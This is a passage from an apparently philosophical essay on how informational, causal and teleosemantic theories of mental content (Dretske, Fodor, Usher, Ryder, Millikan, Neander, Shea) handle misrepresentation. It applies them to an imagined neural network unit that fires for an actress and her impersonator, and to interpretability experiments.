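Counting only reliable causes does not solve the problem, for two reasons that Cummins (1989) gives in *Covariance II*. Any cause becomes reliable if one describes the circumstances in enough detail, because in exactly those circumstances it would produce the same effect again. And some errors are reliable even without such a detailed description, as when a person regularly takes shrews for mice. The impersonator causes this second kind of error. The unit fires on 80% of her pictures and 90% of the actress's, and no theory of meaning explains why the cut-off for reliability should fall between the two. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, counts the difficulty of allowing for reliable error as a major consideration against theories of this general type, including Dretske's and Fodor's.

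Dretske's remedy in 1981 was to let the learning period determine a state's content. While someone is learning a concept, a teacher ensures that the right things cause the new internal state. If something else causes the state later, the state misrepresents it. So if the impersonator appeared only after training, the unit would mean "actress" and its response to the impersonator would be an error.

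Fodor objects that learning has no definite end. This matters less for an artificial network, because engineers usually stop changing the connection strengths at a known moment. His main objection applies to networks too. The impersonator makes the unit fire after training, so she would presumably have made it fire during training if the network had been shown her then. Training therefore correlated the unit's firing with "actress or impersonator" all along, even though the impersonator never appeared. Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the response. Fodor replies that the teacher's intentions would then fix the content, and the theory was not supposed to rely on intentions.

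Fodor later proposed distinguishing the actress from the impersonator by how one causal connection depends on another. By 1986, Dretske was distinguishing them by function. Feser (2010) illustrates this with Dretske's example of a faulty doorbell, whose ringing still means that someone has pressed the button because the bell's function is to signal that.

Defining content by correlation can also make it too narrow. The unit did not fire for five of the 50 pictures of the actress. If its content is whatever makes it fire, perhaps it represents the actress only as she appears in the other 45, for example with her face towards the camera. According to Cummins, this is why Fodor required *every* instance of a thing to cause the state that represents it. Almost nothing meets that requirement, since there are cats that nobody ever notices. Both Fodor and Cummins consider this a more serious problem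 than the disjunction problem.

### Causes other than look-alikes

Impersonators are one kind of unwanted cause. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Adams and Aizawa distinguish four kinds, using a mental state that means "dog" as their example. The actress unit has a counterpart to each.

- Look-alikes: a fox in poor light may activate the "dog" state, as the impersonator activates the actress unit.
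- Direct stimulation: a drug, a tumour or an electrode may activate a state with no dog anywhere near. In an artificial network, steering does the same.
- Associated thoughts: the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may bring dogs to mind. A question about the actress's best-known film may make her unit fire.
- Intermediate links: a dog affects the brain only by way of an image on the retina, so the image is as much a cause as the dog is. For a network, the intermediate link is the grid of pixel values.

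As Adams and Aizawa observe in *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, someone who thinks of a dog by association, on hearing a question about Fido, has no false belief, but a theory must still explain why the thought means "dog" and not "dog or question about Fido". Concept cells that fire during recall are a similar case.

Intermediate causal links are a problem even for a unit that never fires for the wrong person. If the actress affects the unit only through the pixels, then by the data-processing inequality, the unit's firing carries at least as much information about the pixels as about her. Better data on the unit's responses would not reverse this order. A rule that picks the content with the highest mutual information can therefore at best produce a tie between the actress and the picture of her.

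Adams and Aizawa report that there is no generally accepted theory of which causes fix content and which do not. Each attempt seems to rely on the notion of meaning it was supposed to explain.

### How errors look to an interpretability researcher

Interpretability researchers often look for a unit that is active when, and only when, some concept is present in the input. If a network sometimes misidentifies the concept, the unit that represents it will fail this test. Suppose a network that sharpens blurred pictures is given a blurred picture of a cow at night, activates the unit it uses for horses, and produces a sharp picture of a horse. A researcher who compares the unit's activity with the original scenes will find that it responds to horses and to some cows. The unit will look *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, even though it represents only horses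 and the network mistook the cow for one.

The two diagnoses call for different action. If the actress unit mixes two people, a researcher could reasonably look for a cleaner unit elsewhere in the network, perhaps with a sparse autoencoder. If the network has mistaken one woman for the other, there may be no cleaner unit to find, and a method that splits the responses into "actress" and "impersonator" will describe a distinction that the network doesn't make. We can't tell from the counts in the worked example which diagnosis is correct. Some units are polysemantic, so a researcher can't attribute every awkward response to error.

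Comparing networks does not show whether they mistake the impersonator for the actress, for the reason Landau and Keren give against the Platonic representation hypothesis. Suppose two models both place pictures of the impersonator very close to pictures of the actress. They may both represent the actress and make the same error, or both represent a type of face. They would agree equally strongly in either case.

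Some of the agreement between models may not be real. Landau and Keren cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who proved that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations between activations and any given property. After Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the reported similarities between models disappeared, although some more local ones remained. Landau and Keren recommend finding out what a state represents by identifying the parts of the network that carry content and working out how they contribute to success or failure at a task, including which later parts use them.

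### Whether errors show up as bad predictions

Some people think the disjunction problem has an easier solution, because a mistaken state leads to mistaken expectations. In the cow example, if the observer expects the animal to turn out either plain brown or black and white, with equal probability, then "horse or cow at night" describes the observer's state rather well. If the observer confidently expects a horse and a torch reveals a cow, the observer was wrong in a plain, physical sense. On this view, whether the state "really" means "horse" depends only on the predictions it supports.

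This works quite well on some versions of the impersonator case. Suppose a network predicts the next few seconds of a video. The unit fires when the impersonator appears, and the network predicts the actress's voice, but the impersonator speaks in a different one. If later parts of the network had treated the firing as a sign of "actress or impersonator", they would have given some probability to each voice. The predictions therefore favour "actress" over "actress or impersonator" as the unit's content, while its responses to images could not favour either.

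But a network that only attaches names to photographs makes no further prediction to check. The method also can't detect an error if the impersonator copies the actress's voice perfectly as well. Language models raise another problem because they predict text rather than events. If a reporter falls for the impersonator and writes that the actress attended a party, a model that makes the same error will predict the reporter's next words very well while misrepresenting who was there.

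This account also risks circularity, because it must explain why the network's expectation is about "the actress's voice" and not about "her voice or a good imitation". If the explanation appeals to correlation, the disjunction problem returns for the expectation itself. The video example avoids this because one can compare the predicted sound directly with the sound that follows. Many internal states of a network can't be checked this way, so their content would need some other explanation.

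### Whether a representation can be partly right

Another reply is that a representation can be partly right and partly wrong. A person who mistakes a cow for a horse is right that there is a large animal in the field and right about where it is, but wrong about its species. A child's idea of Santa Claus is right about the red suit and the presents but wrong about his existence. If most of what a state conveys corresponds to the world, perhaps an informational theory can tolerate some error.

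This describes the whole network better in the case of the impersonator. Some units may correctly register a woman, a stage and a certain hairstyle while another gets her identity wrong. It also explains how the error can be about the impersonator, since the network represents the person in the picture as the actress. But the claim at issue is about the identity unit, and for that unit the original question remains. We can count the unit as wrong only if it already means "actress" rather than "actress or impersonator". Adding up the correct parts does not settle which it means, because a good impersonator matches the actress in nearly everything except who she is.

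### Whether interpretability needs only what a unit does

An engineer may feel that none of this matters. A label such as "the actress" is shorthand for forecasts about when the unit will fire, what will happen if someone suppresses it, and what the model will talk about if someone amplifies it. If the unit also fires for the impersonator and the model then behaves as if the actress were present, the engineer can record that without deciding whether it is an error or a second meaning, since the choice makes no difference to the behaviour.

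This seems right for cases the engineer has already tested. Someone who knows that the unit fires on eight of ten pictures of the impersonator, and knows what the model does next, can predict what it will do with more pictures like those. But a list of past responses doesn't by itself cover cases nobody has tried, such as a wax figure, a cartoon or the actress at 70. The engineer has to generalise to these, and the two labels suggest different generalisations.

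For example, suppose researchers add a caption to the impersonator's photograph saying that she is a tribute act. If the unit represents the actress and the network can use the caption to correct its error, the unit should fire less. If it represents "actress or impersonator", the caption should not affect its firing. A drop in firing would therefore be evidence for "actress", though not conclusive, since the added words might suppress the unit for some unrelated reason. To check, the researchers could put an equally long but irrelevant caption on the same photograph, and the tribute-act caption on a photograph of the actress herself. If the unit kept firing, they would learn less, because a unit with either content would keep firing if the network could not use captions.

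## Whether causes and statistics can fix what a unit represents

One way to solve the disjunction problem is to keep the idea that a unit's causes determine what it represents, and add a rule about which causes count. Philosophers have proposed several rules based only on causes, laws of nature and statistics. Each has to explain why the unit in the worked example represents only the actress, although it also fires for her impersonator.

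### Normal conditions

According to the philosopher Dennis Stampe's 1977 theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a state represents whatever causes it under normal conditions. For example, the number of rings in a tree stump shows how many years the tree lived, provided the weather was normal. In a very bad year, the tree may not have grown a ring.

For the actress unit, normal conditions might include good light, a short distance and a clear view of the face. If the impersonator makes the unit fire only in dim or distant shots, she isn't part of its content, and its responses to her are errors. The rule also excludes firing caused by steering, because tampering with the network isn't a normal condition. But if the unit also fires for the impersonator in a sharp close-up, the rule makes her part of the content. A defender of the rule could accept this and conclude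 that the unit represented only a type of face all along.

The rule may also imply that the unit represents "the actress in good light" rather than "the actress". Ryder (2006), in *On thinking of kinds*, points out that a representation always tracks its object better under ideal conditions. If content is whatever the unit tracks best, the ideal conditions become part of the content. Replying that good light only helps the network detect the actress assumes that the unit represents the actress. For a unit that represented "the actress in weak light", good light would not be ideal. Ryder also thinks one can't dismiss such contents as unnatural, because a theory of content should help explain why people find some categories natural.

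Fodor adds that even if the unit means "actress" in good light, something must explain why it means the same in fog. Someone could treat fog as the normal condition for a different content, "actress or impersonator", and then the unit would make no mistake in fog either. Researchers face this choice whenever they assemble test images, and if they use only clean, centred portraits, they in effect treat those conditions as normal.

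### The learning period

Dretske proposed in 1981 that a unit represents whatever makes it fire during its learning period. Fodor objected that an impersonator would also have made it fire if she had appeared during that period, so only the teacher's intentions exclude her from what the unit represents.

With an artificial network, researchers can find out what would have happened by training a second copy from the same starting weights and adding pictures of the impersonator labelled with her own name. If the second copy learns to tell the women apart, training would have corrected the response. The correction would come from the labels and the training algorithm, which are physical parts of the process, so Dretske would not need to mention anyone's intentions.

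But the result depends on the labels. If the impersonator had fooled the labellers, her pictures would have carried the actress's name, and training would have strengthened the unit's response to the impersonator. We can say that the unit "would have been corrected" only if we assume accurate labels, and the obvious reason to assume them is that someone wanted the network to recognise the actress. Dretske's rule also makes error impossible during the learning period. On a strict reading, one mislabelled photograph that made the unit fire in training would become part of its content.

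Networks are often trained further for a new task, which raises the question of which learning period determines what a unit represents. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, discusses a similar case in animals. Suppose a monkey learns to sort pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, and one of its brain cells starts responding to cats. The monkey then learns to pick out long-legged animals, and the cell responds to those instead. Usher cites recordings in which cells in monkeys' prefrontal cortex did change their responses after retraining. If the cell's history fixes its content, it should probably still represent cats. Usher finds it more plausible that it now represents long-legged animals. He argues that anyone who agrees because the monkey learned about long-legged animals last is tacitly relying on the cell's present responses.

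### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory, which he published in 1987 and revised in 1990, compares causal connections with one another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a unit represents X if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that Xs make the unit fire.
2. If anything else makes the unit fire, that connection depends on the connection with X, and the connection with X does not depend on it.
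3. This dependence holds at the present moment, whatever order the connections arose in.

The impersonator makes the unit fire because she looks like the actress. If the actress stopped making it fire, the impersonator would stop too. But if the impersonator took off her wig and stopped making it fire, the actress would still do so. The impersonator's effect on the unit depends on the actress's, and not the reverse, so the unit represents the actress.

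Without the third condition, the theory would give odd results. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell does so only because food made it salivate first, but its salivation doesn't mean "food". Similarly, a network might learn to recognise the actress entirely from pictures of her impersonator. The unit would then have responded to the impersonator first, but that wouldn't mean it represents the impersonator.

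The theory is hard to apply to particular people, because laws connect properties and the actress is an individual. Fodor would need to treat "being this woman" as a property that can figure in a law. The second condition also fails when a cell is stimulated directly. An electrode can make a brain cell fire whether or not dogs do, so the electrode's effect does not depend on the effect of dogs. Researchers can steer an artificial network by setting any unit's activation directly, so the condition would fail for every unit. A defender could count only causes that act through the network's ordinary inputs, but would then have to explain "ordinary" without appealing to normal conditions.

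The theory also gives no answer for perfect doubles. The encyclopedia's example is jade, a name people gave to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, before anyone could tell them apart. If jadeite stopped causing the thought "jade", nephrite would stop too, and vice versa. Neither connection is more basic, so on this theory the thought can't mean either mineral, and for similar reasons it can't mean "jade" in general. A unit that responded to both identical twins would likewise have no content.

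Several critics also ask why the dependence should exist at all, since a unit's firing is a physical event that many things should be able to cause independently. The natural explanation is that the unit means "actress" and the network mistakes the impersonator for her. But this is circular, because the theory was supposed to use the dependence to explain what the unit means.

### Breaking one link in a network

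Researchers can change individual connections in an artificial network, so they can test whether the impersonator still activates the unit when the actress no longer can. Nobody can do this in a brain. Suppose the unit fires when the network detects both a hairstyle and a face shape that the two women share. The network also detects the actress's mole and the impersonator's freckles, but these don't yet affect the unit.

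| Change to the network | Response to the actress | Response to the impersonator |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the connection from the hairstyle | Stops | Stops |
| Let freckles suppress the unit | Continues | Stops |
| Let the mole suppress the unit | Stops | Continues |

If researchers tried only the hairstyle and freckle changes, they would conclude that the impersonator's effect on the unit depends on the actress's and not the reverse, as Fodor's theory requires. The mole change gives the opposite result, and it is no larger or stranger than the freckle change. Anyone using the theory must therefore say which changes count, and excluding the mole change because it damages the unit's ability to represent the actress would be circular.

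Retraining doesn't avoid the choice. If researchers train the unit to stay silent for the actress and show it no pictures of the impersonator, it will probably go silent for both. If they also train it to keep firing for the impersonator, the training may produce something like the mole change. The result depends at least as much on the training examples as on what the unit represented beforehand.

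Units that respond to both a face and a printed name raise a different problem for Fodor's theory. If researchers cut the route by which printed words reach such a unit, it would still respond to faces, and vice versa. Neither connection depends on the other, so neither is the basic connection that the theory needs to fix the content. The encyclopedia describes the same problem for a thought that both the sight and the sound of a dog can cause. Fodor's theory therefore doesn't clearly determine what these units represent, even though invariance across forms is often the best evidence that a unit stands for a person.

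### The strongest statistical link

Other philosophers let the strength of a correlation decide. In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), Usher proposes that a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, write his theory as two conditions. A unit *R* represents an entity *S* if

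P(*R* | *S*) > P(*R* | *S*′) for every other entity *S*′, and

P(*S* | *R*) > P(*S* | *R*′) for every other unit *R*′.

The upper condition requires that *S* make the unit fire more reliably than any other entity does. The lower condition requires that no other unit's firing be a better sign of *S*. A unit for mammals may fire at dogs, for example, but it doesn't represent dogs if another unit in the network is a better sign of a dog.

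In the worked example, the unit fires on 90% of pictures of the actress, 80% of pictures of the impersonator, and 88% (53 of 60) of pictures of either woman. "Actress" therefore has the highest rate of the three candidate contents. An either-or content can never have a higher rate than each of its parts, because its rate is a weighted average of theirs.

Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and categories*, defends a similar rule but measures the whole statistical dependence between the unit and its possible causes. Applied to the same counts, the usual measure, mutual information, gives the opposite answer, with about 0.24 bits for "actress or impersonator" and 0.20 for "actress". The wider content scores higher because it covers more of the unit's responses, which mutual information takes into account. Usher's comparison avoids the either-or content but favours narrow contents instead.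 If the unit fires on every picture in which the actress faces the camera, "the actress facing the camera" scores 100% and is selected over "the actress".

Eliasmith's theory does give a clear account of error. It distinguishes what a unit is responding to at the moment from the properties the unit represents that thing as having, which depend on the unit's statistics across all conditions. If those statistics favour the actress, then when the impersonator appears, the unit responds to her but represents her as having the actress's properties, so the mistake is about the impersonator.

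*The Best Test Theory of Extension* (Rupert, 1999) rules out overly narrow contents by considering only natural kinds, such as horses or gold. On this theory, a mental term refers to the kind with the highest success rate for that term, which is the number of times members of the kind have caused the term divided by the number of times they have caused any term. Perhaps only 5% of a person's "horse" thoughts are caused by actual horses, and the rest by conversation or other thoughts. But when a horse causes a thought, that thought is nearly always "horse", so the success rate of horses may exceed 99%.

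Rupert's rule doesn't cover individual people, and it applies only where the thinker has no intention that already settles the term's reference. If we extend it to people, and every picture of the two women activates some identity unit, the success rates are again 90% for the actress and 80% for the impersonator, so the rule selects the actress. "The actress facing the camera" is not a candidate. But Rupert also lets a term refer ambiguously to two kinds if their success rates are roughly equal and all other rates are far lower. Other images activate the actress unit about 0.5% of the time, so this clause could easily bring back "actress or impersonator" as what the unit represents.

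### Mimics and spare copies

Artiga and Sebastián object that a state can respond more reliably to something it misrepresents than to what it represents. Predators avoid the dronefly, a harmless insect, because it looks like a honeybee. Suppose some state in a predator's brain makes it avoid bees. If bees evolved to look less like typical bees, droneflies might activate this state more reliably than bees do. By Usher's rule, the state would then represent droneflies, and it would be unclear why the predator avoided harmless food.

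The actress unit could change in the same way. If the actress cut her hair and her impersonator kept the old style, the unit might fire on 60% of new pictures of the actress but still on 80% of new pictures of the impersonator. The rule would then imply that the unit represents the impersonator, although most people would say that the network had become worse at recognising the actress. Rupert seems willing to accept such results. Artiga and Sebastián reply that accepting them leaves the behaviour unexplained. This objection is strong in the case of predators, but less clearly so for a network that only names photographs.

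They also object that content would depend on how common things are, so killing some bees could change what a predator's state represents. Usher's comparison of entities largely avoids this. If a data set contained 900 pictures of the impersonator and 50 of the actress, most of the unit's responses would be to the impersonator, but it would still respond to 80% of the impersonator's pictures and 90% of the actress's. For the same reason, Usher's theory can allow a nervous animal's "danger" state to be wrong most of the time, as long as danger activates it more reliably than anything else does.

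Redundancy is a problem for Usher's comparison of units. If vision and hearing each have a network that represents the path of a moving object, his rule allows only the network that better indicates the path to represent it. Artificial networks often have such redundancy, including the face-recognition network that Wang and colleagues studied. The rule could allow ties, but redundant units are unlikely to be exactly equal as indicators.

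Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, suggest treating hypotheses about content as statistical models and comparing them with the Akaike Information Criterion. For a model with *k* adjustable numbers and a best likelihood of *L*, the criterion is 2*k* − 2 ln *L*, and lower scores are better. A simple application to the actress unit compares three models:

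| Model of the unit's firing | Adjustable numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for the actress, another for everything else | 2 | 173.9 |
| One rate for either woman, another for everything else | 2 | 109.6 |
| Separate rates for the actress, the impersonator and everything else | 3 | 110.9 |

The comparison favors the either-or model, because the gap between 90% and 80% on so few pictures of the impersonator doesn't justify a third number. This model is probably the best summary of the unit's responses. But someone who thinks the unit misrepresents the impersonator also expects it to respond to her, so a good summary of its responses can't show whether its responses to her are errors.

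### The source of a correlation

Ryder's SINBAD theory concerns why a cell's inputs are correlated. It is a theory of pyramidal cells, which make up 70% to 80% of the neurons in the cerebral cortex. Each pyramidal cell receives its inputs through several branching structures called dendrites. "SINBAD" stands for "a Set of INteracting BAckpropagating Dendrites".

1. Each main dendrite combines its own inputs and passes some activity to the cell body.
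2. The dendrites adjust their connections until they all tend to contribute the same amount. On a cell with two dendrites, each ends up contributing half.
3. If their inputs are unrelated, they can't match. Suppose one dendrite responds to green balls and the other to whistles, each contributing 40 units of activity. If a ball and a whistle happen to occur together, the contributions are equal and nothing changes. The next time a ball appears without a whistle, they are 40 and 0, and the connection from green balls weakens.
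4. If the inputs are correlated, the dendrites can match. When one dendrite also receives a signal for beaks and the other a signal for feathers, those connections strengthen.
5. Beaks and feathers go together because there are birds, which share an evolutionary history. Ryder calls birds the *source* of the correlation, and the cell ends up responding to birds.

A dendrite can also combine its inputs in more complicated ways. One dendrite might respond to "a bird or George Washington, but not both" and another to "round and silvery". Their common source is the American quarter, which has Washington on one side and a bird on the other. Since most of a cell's inputs come from other cells tuned to sources of their own, a cell for tigers may fire in response to a twitching tail or a footprint.

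The cell represents the source that explains how its dendrites came to match as well as they do. Suppose a cell is tuning to cats when a dog, seen in poor conditions, makes it fire. Three of its dendrites match and two do not, so the cell adjusts slightly towards dogs and matches less well overall. Later encounters with cats reverse the change. The dog made the cell fire and altered its connections, but it did not help the dendrites to match, so it isn't part of what the cell represents.

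The same reasoning separates the actress from most of her correlates. Her face, voice, name and films go together because they all belong to one woman. Her name correlates with the other items but doesn't explain why they go together. The impersonator has her face and hairstyle but not her voice or usual co-stars, so only some dendrites would match. The theory also deals with the retinal image better than its rivals do, since an image of the actress's face doesn't explain why that face goes with a particular voice.

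On Ryder's theory, what the Aniston cell represents would depend on its inputs. If its dendrites had matched signals for Aniston's face, voice and name, it would represent her. If they had matched her face with Kudrow's and with the *Friends* theme tune, it would represent the series, which is their common source. The recordings don't show which inputs the cell used. Most of the recordings also come from the hippocampus and amygdala, whereas Ryder's theory is about the cortex.

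An impersonator who copied everything and appeared often enough during learning would help to explain why the dendrites matched. Ryder calls such a cell equivocal, because it responds to two things as if they were one. So the theory allows either-or contents, but only when both things contributed to the cell's success.

Ryder doesn't think causes and correlations alone fix what a cell represents. He argues that evolution shaped the cortex to build models of the world based on the sources of correlations, and that this gives each cell the function of corresponding to one source. Usher replies that with different starting connections, the same cell could have tuned to something else and predicted just as well, so a general function of prediction can't explain why it represents birds in particular. He also doubts that the matching rule is biologically realistic, because what each dendrite does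 would have to depend on how many dendrites the cell has.

Units in most artificial networks have no dendrites that adjust to match one another. CLIP is a partial analogue, because its training makes the output for a picture match the output for its caption. A face and a name often occur together because they belong to the same person. But words printed in a picture also tend to appear in its caption, and that correlation comes from the word itself. This may be one reason CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds to the printed word "spider".

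### Agreement by chance

All these statistical theories assume that researchers can tell a real correlation from an accidental one, which becomes harder as networks grow. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines the evidence that large models come to represent things in similar ways. Its proofs concern similarity scores between two models, although Landau and Keren suggest that they concern correlations between activations and a property of the world.

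They identify two ways in which size can inflate these scores. One is width, the number of dimensions in a layer. For some common measures, the score that two unrelated sets of activations get by chance grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of test inputs. The other is depth, the number of layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. With more layers to compare, the best match looks better even if every match is accidental.

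To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that each item in one model was paired with a random item in the other. They repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffled data rarely reached. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text. On one measure of overall similarity, the correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure of whether the models agree about each item's ten nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

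So the models increasingly agree about which items are close together, but there is little evidence that they agree about the overall arrangement. Shi, Han and colleagues (*From Plato to Aristotle*, 2026) argue that such measures test stronger and weaker kinds of agreement, and that the original hypothesis was about a strong kind but the evidence for it showed only a weak one. Agreement about neighbours also helps little with the impersonator, since any model that mistakes her for the actress will place the two close together.

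Anyone who searches a network for "the actress unit" risks finding a match by chance. Suppose researchers show 20 images, ten of them of the actress, to a network with a million units that each fire at random half the time. The chance that a given unit fires on all ten images of the actress and none of the others is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If the units are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one will fire in this pattern. Researchers can check for chance matches by shuffling the labels on the images and running the entire search again.

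### Changing both the inputs and the weights

Of the theories above, Ryder's suggests the most useful experiment, because it makes content depend on what explains the unit's present connections. Researchers can train copies of a small network with some of the data removed. If the unit still forms without pictures of the impersonator, the impersonator does not explain it. If it still forms without the actress, she doesn't explain it either, and the unit may have learned a type of face from many similar women. Researchers could also remove the co-star, or every caption that contains the actress's name.

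Unlike the mole and freckle changes, this experiment doesn't require researchers to choose a particular edit to the weights. But leaving out the pictures also changes the rest of the training, and training a large model repeatedly would be very expensive. A unit in one copy may have no exact counterpart in another, and picking the most similar unit risks the chance matches that Gröger and colleagues describe.

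Researchers can change the inputs to test which correlates the unit's activation depends on. They can pair the actress's face with the wrong name, or put the impersonator among the actress's usual co-stars. If the activation depends on the face and not on what accompanies it, the unit probably doesn't represent the name or the co-stars.

Neither method can determine whether the unit represents the actress or pictures of her. Researchers could generate a realistic image of her in a scene she never took part in, and the unit would presumably fire. That would be an error if the unit represents the actress, but not if it represents a kind of picture. A network that receives only images would respond the same way in either case. Artiga and Sebastián suggest that a unit can correlate best with something nearby, such as an image, and still have the function of representing something further away.

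## Whether the function a unit acquired in training fixes what it represents

A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, a unit might have the function of representing the actress and fail to perform it when her impersonator makes it fire. Philosophers call theories that explain content by function *teleosemantic*. These theories don't require the actress to be the unit's most frequent or most reliable cause, so they can allow for errors that the statistical theories could not.

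Most teleosemantic theories base functions on a history of selection, because basing them on the purposes of whoever is studying the unit would make the explanation circular. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, they usually define a trait's function as the effect that explains why selection favoured traits of that type in the recent past. Salivary glands have the function of secreting saliva because animals with such glands benefited from it. The heart's thumping noise is only a side effect, because it did not help our ancestors to survive. A trait can also lose its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of the emu, whose wings no longer have the function of flight although its ancestors' forelimbs did.

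### Four teleosemantic theories

Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, but he saw a difficulty with certain ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down to the oxygen-free sediment they need. A bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. When this happens, the bacteria's magnets misrepresent where the sediment is if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but they misrepresent nothing if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field.

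In 1988, Dretske based a theory on functions that an animal acquires by learning. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, explains the theory using the example of a light that comes on when there is a peanut to an animal's right.

1. The light causes some state in the animal's brain.
2. The animal reaches to the right and gets the peanut.
3. This reward strengthens the connection between the brain state and reaching to the right.
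4. The connection grew stronger because the light indicated a peanut on the right, so that is what the state comes to represent.

If the light later comes on without a peanut, the state is mistaken.

Ruth Millikan's theory, first published in 1984, concerns the *consumer*, the part of a system that acts on a representation. The representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer's response to succeed in the way that led selection to favour it. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the slap means "danger here, now". Beavers can benefit from this signal even if many slaps are false alarms. *Teleosemantics* describes monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. These responses suit a leopard, an eagle and a snake respectively, so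 the three calls have different contents.

Karen Neander's theory concerns the system that produces a representation instead. A state of the visual system represents red if selection favoured the system for going into that state in response to red things. On her theory, the state represents the object rather than an intermediate link such as the light it reflects, because selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

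Shea doubts that researchers can usually identify consumers in a brain, because its circuits contain so many loops and shortcuts, so he starts instead with what the whole system achieves. A *task function* is an outcome that the system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions, and that some process has stabilised. The process may be natural selection, learning from feedback or, for a living organism, the outcome's contribution to its survival. Deliberate design can also give a system a task function. When content depends on correlation, a state represents the condition whose correlation with it most directly explains how the system achieves the outcome. This may not be the strongest correlation, but researchers can look for it by asking which correlation would most affect the system's success if it became weaker or stronger.

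### The frog and the pellet

A frog darts out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. The target is usually an insect, but an experimenter can get the same response with an inedible pellet. The theories disagree about whether the frog makes a mistake when it responds to the pellet.

| Theory | What the state behind the snap represents | Is the response to the pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
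| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Shea | A fly, or a flying nutritious object | Yes |
| Dretske (1988) | Nothing that could explain the snap, if the frog didn't learn it | The question doesn't arise |

Fodor argued that selection can't determine whether a frog's response represents flies or small, dark moving things. If all the flies around a frog are small, dark moving things and all such things are flies, a frog that catches one also catches the other, and both descriptions of its success are equally good. Shea replies that selection is a causal process. Frogs with this response survived because what they caught was nutritious, not because it was small and dark, even if those properties always occurred together.

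This reply is convincing about why catching flies helped, but it leaves a further ambiguity. Selection often favours a trait for a chain of effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes antelopes whose altered haemoglobin let them take up more oxygen, so that they could graze on higher ground, eat better and resist disease. Each of these effects helped the trait to spread. The frog's visual system helped the frog's ancestors both because it responded to small, dark moving things and because this response brought them food. Neander bases the content on the earlier effect and Millikan on the later one.

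Neander argues that the frog's visual system represents small, dark moving things rather than food, because it can't detect nutritional value and so can't have been selected for responding to it. Her theory still allows for errors, as when frogs with certain kinds of brain damage snap at an experimenter's hand or even at their own limbs, which are not small, dark moving things of the right kind. She also argues that the contents her theory assigns are more useful to scientists who study how vision works. The contents Millikan assigns better explain why the behaviour exists. Perhaps the choice between them depends partly on whether one wants to explain how vision works or why the behaviour exists. Shea accepts that his own theory leaves the content indeterminate between "fly" and "flying nutritious object".

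Paul Pietroski's 1992 story of the kimus sharpens the disagreement. Kimus are imaginary animals that were originally colour-blind. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. Every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red of the rising sun, which keeps them away from the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only for this reason. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means something like "fewer snorfs this way", although a kimu might not recognise a snorf standing in front of it. On Neander's theory, it means "red". If someone plants a red flag among the snorfs, the kimus will walk towards it. Predicting this requires knowing that the state responds to red, whatever explains its spread.

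### A duplicate without a history

If content depends on history, two physically identical systems can differ in what they represent. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a particle-for-particle duplicate of himself that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman would talk just as Davidson did. But no selection has shaped its brain, so on standard teleosemantic theories its states have no functions and are about nothing, a conclusion many people find hard to believe.

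Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is wrong. People in 1700 could easily imagine water that was not H₂O, but there could be no such thing. Others think we can still learn from Swampman. Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, agrees that an imaginary creature is a poor counterexample to a theory about a scientific category. He recommends using it like an experiment that removes a part to see whether an explanation still works without it. For example, one can imagine a physics laboratory appearing in a universe without conscious beings. Its quantum experiments would come out as usual, so consciousness plays no part in what physicists mean by "observation". If explanations that cite representations would work just as well for Swampman, selection history may play no part in them.

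Shea answers that history does contribute to these explanations. He imagines two monkeys that appear by chance. One reaches for grapes, and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At first, nothing makes one right and the other wrong. After a while, reaching for grapes has fed the first monkey and strengthened its habit, so it now has a standard of success. Swampman would therefore begin without contents but acquire them through learning and survival. This is much easier to accept than the view that Swampman would still represent nothing after years of ordinary life.

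Landau and Keren think that Shea's version also suits artificial networks better than theories that require biological evolution. But his answer to Swampman helps less with a network version of the case. Suppose someone fills a file with random numbers that happen to match the weights of a trained face-recognition network exactly. The actress unit in the trained network can have a function, but the matching unit in the duplicate cannot, even though both respond identically to every picture. Shea's monkeys soon acquire functions because they learn, whereas most networks stop changing after training. Using the duplicate would not give it any functions unless someone trained it further, or kept and copied it because it worked.

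Nobody will ever encounter such a duplicate, but the case shows what kind of evidence these theories require. If they are right, a researcher who has a network's weights and can run it on any input may still be unable to determine what its units represent without knowing how it was trained.

### Gradient descent as selection

Developers train most networks by gradient descent. They measure the network's error on some examples with a number called the *loss*, *L*. The training program then works out how a tiny change in each weight *w* would change the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

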